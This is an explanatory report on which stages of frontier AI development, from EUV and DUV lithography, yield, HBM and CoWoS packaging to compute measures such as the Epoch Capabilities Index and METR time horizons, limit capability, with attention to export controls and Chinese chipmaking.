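# Which stages of AI development determine frontier capability

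## How frontier AI is built, and how to tell which stage matters

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier capability is what the best of these models can do. Producing and running one takes a long chain of work, from making chips in a factory to answering users' questions in a data centre. Governments that want to slow, steer or watch AI development usually act on one or two stages. Whether they succeed depends on how much those stages matter to the finished model.

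### From silicon to a model in use

Building frontier AI starts with specialised chips. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training or running it takes an enormous number of multiplications, which these chips do in parallel. Factories print the chips' circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography, and then cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies.

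A die on its own would spend most of its time waiting for data. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of memory chips, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the die. Joining dies and HBM into one unit is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sells its version as CoWoS.

Data-centre operators connect very large numbers of these units and supply them with power and cooling. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. A site that draws a gigawatt, roughly what a million US homes use, takes about two years to build. Developers count computing power, or compute, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and give the size of a training run as a total, such as 10^26 FLOP.

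Researchers use some of that compute for experiments. Before committing to a large run, they train many smaller models to learn which designs, settings and data mixtures work best. What they learn improves algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods or data cut the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a new method matches last year's result with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled.

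The large run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. All later training is called post-training, and most of it is now reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

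Once a model is deployed, the compute it uses to answer is called inference-time compute. More of it allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts at the same problem, so a finished model's ability depends partly on how much compute it is given.

Governments have tried to control AI at different stages of this chain. Export restrictions on lithography machines target the making of dies. The US controls of October 2022 targeted finished chips and, as Gupta and Reddie recount in *The LLM Mirage* (2026), set thresholds for total processing power and the speed of the links between chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 targeted large training runs by singling out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Gupta and Reddie criticise this whole approach and trace part of it to Ben Buchanan's "AI Triad" of data, algorithms and compute. Buchanan thought data was overrated as a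 choke point and favoured compute, because a few suppliers make the advanced chips and governments can license their export. This is a good argument about enforcement, but it leaves open how much capability depends on compute.

### Why capability has no fixed shares

There is often no single answer to how much of a model's capability comes from chips, data or any other input, because of the way the inputs combine.

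Some inputs have to go together. Take a chip company (the numbers are invented) that each month has dies for 100,000 processors, HBM for 60,000 and packaging capacity for 80,000. In thousands, its output is

output = min(a, b, c) = min(100, 60, 80) = 60.

Doubling the supply of dies would not raise output. HBM for another 10,000 processors would raise it to 70,000, and more HBM would keep helping until output reached 80,000, where packaging becomes the limit. HBM is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The share of output each input accounts for depends on the test used. Removing any one input cuts output to zero, so by that test each accounts for all of it. If the test is how much a little more of an input would add, HBM accounts for all of it and the other two for none. Economists call inputs of this kind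 complements.

Other inputs are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of another. Suppose a model's score on some task is a + b/2, where a is units of training compute and b is units of inference-time compute. With a = 60 and b = 80, the score is 100. If a law then caps training compute at 30 units, the developer can restore the score to 100 by using 60 more units of inference-time compute, so the cap raises the developer's costs without reducing capability.

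Multiplication falls in between, and it is common in AI. Researchers often treat the effective size of a training run as physical compute times algorithmic efficiency. If each grows tenfold, from 1 to 10, the product rises from 1 to 100. Whichever grows first adds 9, and the other then adds 90, so the credit each gets depends on the order. On a logarithmic scale each gets exactly half, but that split results from the choice of scale and isn't evidence about AI.

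The elasticity of substitution is the standard measure of how far one input can replace another. It is zero under the min rule and rises as replacement gets easier. Inputs are usually called complements below one and substitutes above it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between researchers' labour and research compute, using data from four firms. With plain compute as the input, the estimate is 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other readily. When compute is instead measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, the estimate falls to about −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would mean extra researchers could achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. The same firms' data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on how the input is defined. It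 is not obvious which version is right, and the data are thin and have reliability problems, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

Leverage is a more useful quantity than a share. It is how much frontier capability would change if the supply or quality of one stage changed and the other stages were free to adjust. It depends heavily on how long they have to adjust. A developer can move existing chips from training to answering questions fairly quickly, but a new gigawatt data centre takes two years to build. A shortage may therefore have high leverage over one year and hardly any over five.

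### Five questions about a stage

A stage's leverage, and a government's chance of using it, depend on the answers to five questions.

1. How much does a little more of the stage add? This concerns the next unit, whatever the total has been. Pretraining could be the source of most of what a model knows even if the next doubling of it added little.
2. Is it the binding constraint now? Constraints move. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates held, the largest training runs would take up a growing share of the world's chips until chip supply itself set the limit.
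3. Can another stage replace it, and at what price? A substitute that costs ten times as much still leaves a rich developer able to proceed and may stop a poor one.
4. Can rivals copy its results? Methods travel in papers and with employees who change jobs, and a model's answers can serve as training material for a competitor. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. A stage can add a great deal and still give the developer that paid for it only a short lead.
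5. Can an outsider observe or restrict it? Chips pass through customs and data centres draw power, so officials can count them. Gupta and Reddie see this measurability as a main reason why compute became the thing that US policy regulates. A better training recipe leaves no such trace.

Which stage matters most can differ between a leading developer and one catching up. The leader has to find out by experiment which methods work, so research compute may be its tightest constraint. A follower that can read about those methods, or train on the leader's outputs, avoids much of that experimentation and may run short of something else, such as chips for serving its customers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of the time were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a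 year, a gap of four or five months. A control that holds a follower back by a year may not slow the frontier at all, so a government should know which of the two it wants to slow.

### Three yardsticks and their faults

All of this presupposes some way of measuring capability. Three measures are in common use, and each favours some stages over others.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen. The model predicts the text one piece at a time, and its error on each piece is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that piece. A probability of one in eight gives an error of 3 bits, and one in four gives 2 bits, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute and data, so it is useful for comparing pretraining methods.

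Loss is a poor measure of progress in the stages after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its loss, and loss also doesn't capture the gains from longer reasoning when the model is used. Losses from different developers are seldom comparable, because the figure depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. No one can tell from a drop of a tenth of a bit whether a model has become able to repair a broken program.

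The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores finished models instead. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single number; Epoch AI counted 41 of them in mid-2026. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α_b = 1, a model whose capability is two units higher scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the unknowns at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

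For the published index, Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and the frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI intends a ten-point difference to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the assumed shape of σ. Another curve would widen some gaps and narrow others.

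A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on one involving images, where Google's Gemini models beat their predictions. Developers can also tune their models to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones. Each score is also for a model at a particular setting, such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)" in Ho and colleagues' list, so it combines the effects of training and inference-time compute.

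METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, expresses capability in human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks against the clock, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model:

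log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. Each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The horizon is the t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β); with α = 7 and β = 1 it would be 128 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This does not mean that GPT-5 worked alone for that long, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Nor was every two-hour task a coin toss. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third.

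Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The trend across models is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

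However, the difficulty of a tenfold gain in time horizon depends on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons also vary between fields. According to METR's note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software.

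The ECI and the time horizon are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in (log) time horizons. But the two measures share a bias, because both rely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning (RL) works best on such tasks. When Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress, the three measures that showed one focused heavily on programming and mathematics. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore overstate how much RL improves performance across work in general.

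METR has begun to test for this. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even so, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

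Internal company figures suggest a wide gap between performance on benchmarks and in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap may come from different definitions of a task and of success. A constant gap would have little effect on comparisons between stages, but Naam finds that it is widening. If so, a stage that mainly improves performance on tidy, checkable tasks will look more powerful than it is.

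## Lithography and the making of processor dies

The chain begins with the dies that do a model's arithmetic, and lithography is the most difficult step in making them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced dies. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep the best machines out of China, four years before it restricted AI chips.

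### How light prints a chip

A factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it from a mask, a plate that carries the design for one layer of the chip. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and other machines etch or fill the material underneath. The factory repeats this cycle for each of the dozens of layers in a modern processor.

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

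smallest pitch = 2 k₁ λ / NA.

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and a layer of water between lens and wafer that raises NA to 1.35. In theory they can reach a pitch of about 72 nm, but in practice factories stop at 76 to 80 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 20 nm. This light is very hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

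A factory without EUV can still get below a pitch of 76 nm by multiple patterning. In one common version, it prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, deposits a thin film on the sides of each line and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. A second round brings it to 20 nm.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, depends on this technique. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, its most advanced process. The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is too fine for one round of doubling and suggests that SMIC used two. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are at the limit of what one round can produce. SMIC reaches 113 million transistors per square millimetre this way, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process,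 which uses EUV and doesn't need two rounds of doubling on any layer.

Each round of multiple patterning adds deposition and etching steps, often more masks, and another chance for layers to be misaligned by a few nanometres. Each round also takes time. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend AI processor takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished product at SMIC, while TSMC needs about three months for similar processes.

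### From smaller transistors to cheaper training

A lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a die. Doubling the transistor density doubles the number of transistors that fit in that area and roughly doubles the number of multiplications per second. Smaller transistors also use less energy each time they switch, so a chip does more FLOP per watt. This energy gain has lagged behind the density gain since the mid-2000s, when designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, but it is still large over several generations. Ahmad and Wagner compare the Kirin's main core with a low-power Apple core made on a newer TSMC process. The Apple core is 20% faster and draws 1 watt, while the Kirin core draws 4.5 watts, although some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design.

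To see what this does to the cost of training, take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can do 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40% of that in practice (the numbers are illustrative). The run takes

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, the run uses up about $59 million worth of chips. Electricity adds less than $6 million, at one kilowatt per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Chips half as fast, with the same price and power draw, would double both amounts, and the developer would need 200,000 of them to finish in 29 days. An older process therefore makes a given training run more expensive without making it impossible.

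Real chips differ by more than a factor of two, but lithography directly accounts for only part of the gap. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to start selling in late 2026. The B300 performs 6.75 times as many low-precision operations per second. At likely prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much of this performance per dollar, and the two chips may offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in actual use.

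Transistor density explains at most a factor of two of that 6.75-fold difference. Even N3P, the newer TSMC process that Nvidia has chosen for its next generation, is only twice as dense as SMIC's N+3. Much of the rest comes from die area. The B300 joins two dies of nearly the maximum size, while the Ascend 950 joins two of about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in Huawei's previous chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, so the weaker process probably reduces performance through die size as well as density.

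### Yield and the number of wafers

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A escapes them all with probability

Y = e^(−A·D).

Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get larger. Suppose a company wants the computing power of a million large dies made on a modern process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre. An older process has half the transistor density and, because of its extra patterning steps, 0.3 defects per square centimetre. A standard wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres or 143 dies of 400.

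| Process and die size | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good dies needed | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern, 800 mm² | 45% | 29 | 1 million | 35,000 |
| Older, 800 mm² | 9% | 6 | 2 million | 340,000 |
| Older, 400 mm² | 30% | 43 | 4 million | 93,000 |

With large dies, the older process needs ten times as many wafers, a factor of two from lower density and a factor of five from lower yield. Halving the die size recovers most of the loss, but the company then has to package four million dies instead of one million. Real yields are usually better than the formula gives, because makers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same combination of smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

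### The case that lithography decides

Every AI processor must pass through this stage, and very few companies can do the work. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML, which makes the machines, relies on 5,100 suppliers. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, and TSMC first used it to make 5 nm chips in 2020. (Names like "5 nm" label generations of process and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) Canon and Nikon, the other established makers of lithography machines, never brought a commercial EUV machine to market. ASML also has about 99% of the market for immersion DUV. A competitor would have to reproduce both the machine and its supply chain, then spend years tuning the machine with a chipmaker.

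Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity, according to Epoch AI, and a die has to be made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If TSMC's factories stopped, the supply of new frontier chips would nearly stop within months, and no other company could quickly replace the lost production.

Multiple patterning does not offer SMIC a way to catch up either. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre on its next process and 164 million on the one after, but each step would cost more and leave less margin for error. TSMC's N3P is already at 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend, and its chips would then have nearly four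 times as many transistors per unit of area as Huawei's.

Lithography is indispensable to AI, but so are other stages. Whether it is the binding constraint depends on how much advanced wafer capacity AI chips leave for other products. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12% of the world's advanced wafers but over 90% of its HBM and advanced packaging. Epoch AI puts total supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so the four companies' share was about 400,000. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and computers, whose makers AI companies can usually outbid. Another EUV machine at TSMC would have added very little to the number of AI chips made in 2025.

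Epoch AI also notes that advanced wafers have been in tight supply since 2023, so AI companies that want more have to take them from other buyers. The amount they can take is limited. If their demand doubled each year and total supply stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years. New factories will delay that point, but lithography could well become a constraint on the leading companies before 2030.

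The effect of export controls also depends on timing. ASML has already shipped hundreds of EUV machines, and these would keep printing chips even if it never sold another. Stopping new sales would hardly change frontier capability within a year, though it would limit TSMC's expansion after that. A country that never received any EUV machines, however, has none to fall back on and cannot get them by outbidding other buyers.

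### Chinese fabrication in late 2026

China is such a country, and its most advanced process is still SMIC's N+3. Measurements in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* show that it falls well short of the leading commercial 5 nm processes. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips with DUV, but according to the AI Futures Project, it had not reached a viable yield by mid-2026.

SMIC does not publish yields, and outside estimates are rough. The lowest comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported that only one in five dies met the required standard for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects low yields on N+3 for dies much larger than a phone's, and concludes that the process will not be viable for data-centre chips. Huawei is nevertheless using N+3 for the Ascend 950, with its smaller dies. This suggests that the yield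 is high enough for a company with no better supplier, even if it would be too low for one that had to compete with Nvidia on price.

Estimates of Huawei's output also differ. In 2025, people familiar with its plans put its 2026 output at about 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 processors at two dies each, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI's more recent median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million processors, up from 800,000 in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal has reported the same figure for 2026. Because each processor is less powerful than an Nvidia H100, 1.5 million of them have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*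 (Peddie, 2026).

Epoch AI names HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's production, and dies are probably not in short supply. About 1.07 million of the 1.5 million processors in Epoch AI's figure are Ascend 950s, which contain 2.14 million dies. At 143 dies per wafer and the pessimistic yield of 20%, they would take about 75,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. The year's Ascend 950s would therefore need about five weeks of SMIC's advanced output at the 2026 rate. Phone processors and other AI chips compete for the same wafers, and the capacity figure is a forecast, but the margin is wide.

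Memory therefore limits how much EUV would help Huawei today. If SMIC matched TSMC's density but memory still limited Huawei to the same number of processors, the computing power of those processors would roughly double. Good yields would also allow dies of twice the area, which might double it again. Huawei would still produce less than a sixth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and with the same memory its faster chips would spend more time waiting for data. But as Chinese factories make more HBM, the weakness of the dies will matter more. Epoch AI expects this weakness to start replacing memory as Huawei's main constraint by 2028.

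China needs DUV machines to make more chips on its current processes, and it already has many. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy some models. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai also started producing immersion machines, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The plan is for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The Chinese machine still needs testing and is far from matching ASML's.

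The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project, extrapolating from ASML's history, forecasts that machines good enough for 7 nm chips will be in large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038, which is a more demanding milestone.

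China's EUV effort is at the prototype stage. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that former ASML engineers built a machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, partly from components of older ASML machines. The machine produces EUV light, but as of the latest reports it had not made a working chip. According to TechSpot, the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its output as 15 watts. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts.

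A machine that can make a working chip still needs years of development before a factory can run it at a profit. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and commercial production with EUV began in 2019. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade, and experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that a viable machine will exist by then. The AI Futures Project's method gives 2037 to 2044 for large-scale use at 5 nm.

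Those dates may be too late, because China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover and has hired some of the people who found them. AI could also shorten the work, since ASML developed EUV without coding agents or automated researchers. The AI Futures Project counts the effect of these tools among the largest uncertainties in its forecast. The tools could write much of the control software and improve simulations, but engineers would still have to test each change on real wafers.

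## Advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and power

A finished die still needs memory beside it, dense wiring between the two, and a building with enough electricity to run it. In 2025, packaging and memory limited the number of AI processors, also called accelerators, more than lithography did, though they get less attention.

### How dies and memory become an accelerator

HBM consists of DRAM, the type of main memory that phones and computers use. A memory maker cuts tiny vertical holes through each DRAM die, fills them with metal and grinds the die very thin. It then stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die that communicates with the processor. According to TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026), the difficulty of this kind of assembly increasingly limits the growth of HBM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM.

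In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, thin layers of silicon with very dense wiring, and places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer. It then cuts the interposers apart and mounts each on a substrate, a larger base of plastic, glass fibre and copper that connects to the circuit board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory.

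Nvidia's H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres with six positions for memory around it. SemiAnalysis notes that only five hold HBM, for a total of 80 gigabytes (GB), and the sixth can hold a blank piece of silicon for support. Nvidia's newer Rubin processor joins two large dies and eight stacks of twelve memory dies each, according to a New York Times article that Parekh quotes in *AI*. If assembly of such a package fails, the good dies and memory in it are lost too.

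### Why memory limits training and use

Take a chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second and reads 3.5 × 10^12 bytes per second from its HBM, both close to the figures for an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 GB. To write one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read every parameter and do about two operations with each:

reading: 70 × 10^9 / (3.5 × 10^12) = 20 milliseconds

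arithmetic: 2 × 70 × 10^9 / 10^15 = 0.14 milliseconds.

The chip spends 99% of its time waiting for memory and generates at most 50 tokens a second. Doubling its FLOP/s would barely change that rate, while doubling its HBM bandwidth would nearly double it.

Operators reduce this waste by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. In this example, with about 140 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. But the chip must also store data on each conversation in its HBM, and a long conversation can take up several gigabytes. An 80 GB chip has only 10 GB left after storing the parameters, so it may run out of room long before 140 users. Nvidia's H200, with 141 GB, would have seven times as much room left.

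Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so reading the parameters takes less of the time, but it needs far more memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including running averages of past corrections. For the same model, that comes to 1.1 terabytes, which fills 14 chips with 80 GB each or four of Nvidia's B300 chips with 288 GB each. Spreading a model over more chips also increases the time they spend exchanging data. Reinforcement learning needs fast memory as well, because the model generates many attempts in the same way that it answers users.

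### How Epoch AI counted the components

The four largest AI chip designers accounted for over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but about 12% of advanced logic. These are estimates from an indirect count, because neither TSMC nor its customers publish how many components go into AI chips.

Epoch AI started with chip sales. It divided company revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips of each type, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then converted chips into components. For packaging, the formula is

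CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield).

The formula for logic wafers also includes die yield. For HBM, Epoch AI multiplied the gigabytes in each chip by the price per gigabyte, so the HBM share is measured by value.

Epoch AI calculated the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and used Micron's figure of $35 billion for the HBM market in 2025. For packaging, it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity, which were 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

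A chip sold in March used memory and packaging capacity from January or earlier, so Epoch AI compared chips with the supply of HBM and CoWoS eight weeks before shipment and the supply of logic dies 16 weeks before. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, it gave each a range and recalculated the shares 10,000 times with random values from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation). The published figures are medians with 90% intervals.

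Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a later, quarterly version of the data puts the 2025 shares slightly lower, at 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic. This version counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it and shortens the lag for dies to ten weeks. Its results are mostly close to outside estimates. For example, it puts AMD's 2025 use at 55,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with JP Morgan's estimate of 52,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips, at 81,000 wafers compared with JP Morgan's 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure may include chips for other companies.

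The count probably understates what Google and Amazon used, because Epoch AI could not estimate their stocks of unsold chips and parts. It also leaves out Chinese designers, Meta and Microsoft. Their purchases fall into a remainder called "Other", which also includes idle capacity and errors in the model.

All three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. This is better evidence of a shortage than AI companies' high share of HBM and CoWoS capacity, which would be high even in a glut because hardly anyone else buys it.

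### What doubling each input would have done

The revised shares give a rough answer. Set the four companies' production in 2025 at 100, and suppose that they could have bought the world's entire supply of each component. Their output would have been

output = min(logic, packaging, memory) = min(100/0.10, 100/0.87, 100/0.90) = min(1,000, 115, 111) = 111.

With actual production set at 100, the supply of HBM limited possible production to 111. Doubling logic wafers or packaging alone would not have raised that limit. Doubling HBM alone would have raised it only to 115, where packaging becomes the limit, and doubling both HBM and packaging would have raised it to 222. Logic wafers would have become the limit only at 1,000, ten times actual production, or about eight times if the original 12% is right. Both figures assume that makers of phones and computers gave up all their advanced wafers.

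The annual figures hide a change in the binding constraint during the year. The same calculation by quarter gives:

| Quarter | Four companies' share of CoWoS | Their share of HBM | Gain from doubling CoWoS alone | Gain from doubling HBM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% | 53% | none |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% | 16% | none |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% | none | 15% |

TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, while Nvidia moved to chips with much more memory. Between early 2024 and late 2025, high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI. The quarterly shares are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend heavily on assumptions about when each component was used. But the shift from packaging to memory matches what suppliers reported at the time.

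### Where the constraint lies in 2026

Memory has become even scarcer. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026). The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

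The true gap is probably smaller than SK hynix's figure, because sellers have reasons to overstate demand and buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage. The company's profits are stronger evidence of a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating profit was about 80% of its revenue, a margin a memory maker could hardly earn if customers could buy from other suppliers.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). The paper estimates that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. At three to one, the freed capacity would produce only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. Ordinary DRAM has also become so expensive that it can be as profitable as HBM, so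 memory makers have less reason to switch capacity to HBM.

SK hynix said that some customers were choosing stacks of eight dies instead of twelve to build more accelerators from a limited supply, and that denser dies would make up for much of the difference. The min formula assumes a fixed amount of memory per chip, but in practice a shortage leads partly to fewer accelerators and partly to accelerators with less memory.

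The supply of logic chips has also tightened, much sooner than the tenfold margin of 2025 would suggest. The main families of AI chips are all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process, so spare capacity on older processes does little to help. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI products, including the CPUs and network chips used with accelerators, would take just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 60%, AI output could grow by only two-thirds before it used every wafer. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers, TSMC could make dies for about 700,000 more Rubin processors, but these would also need HBM.

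TSMC must build more cleanrooms before it can install more machines. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm factory in Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

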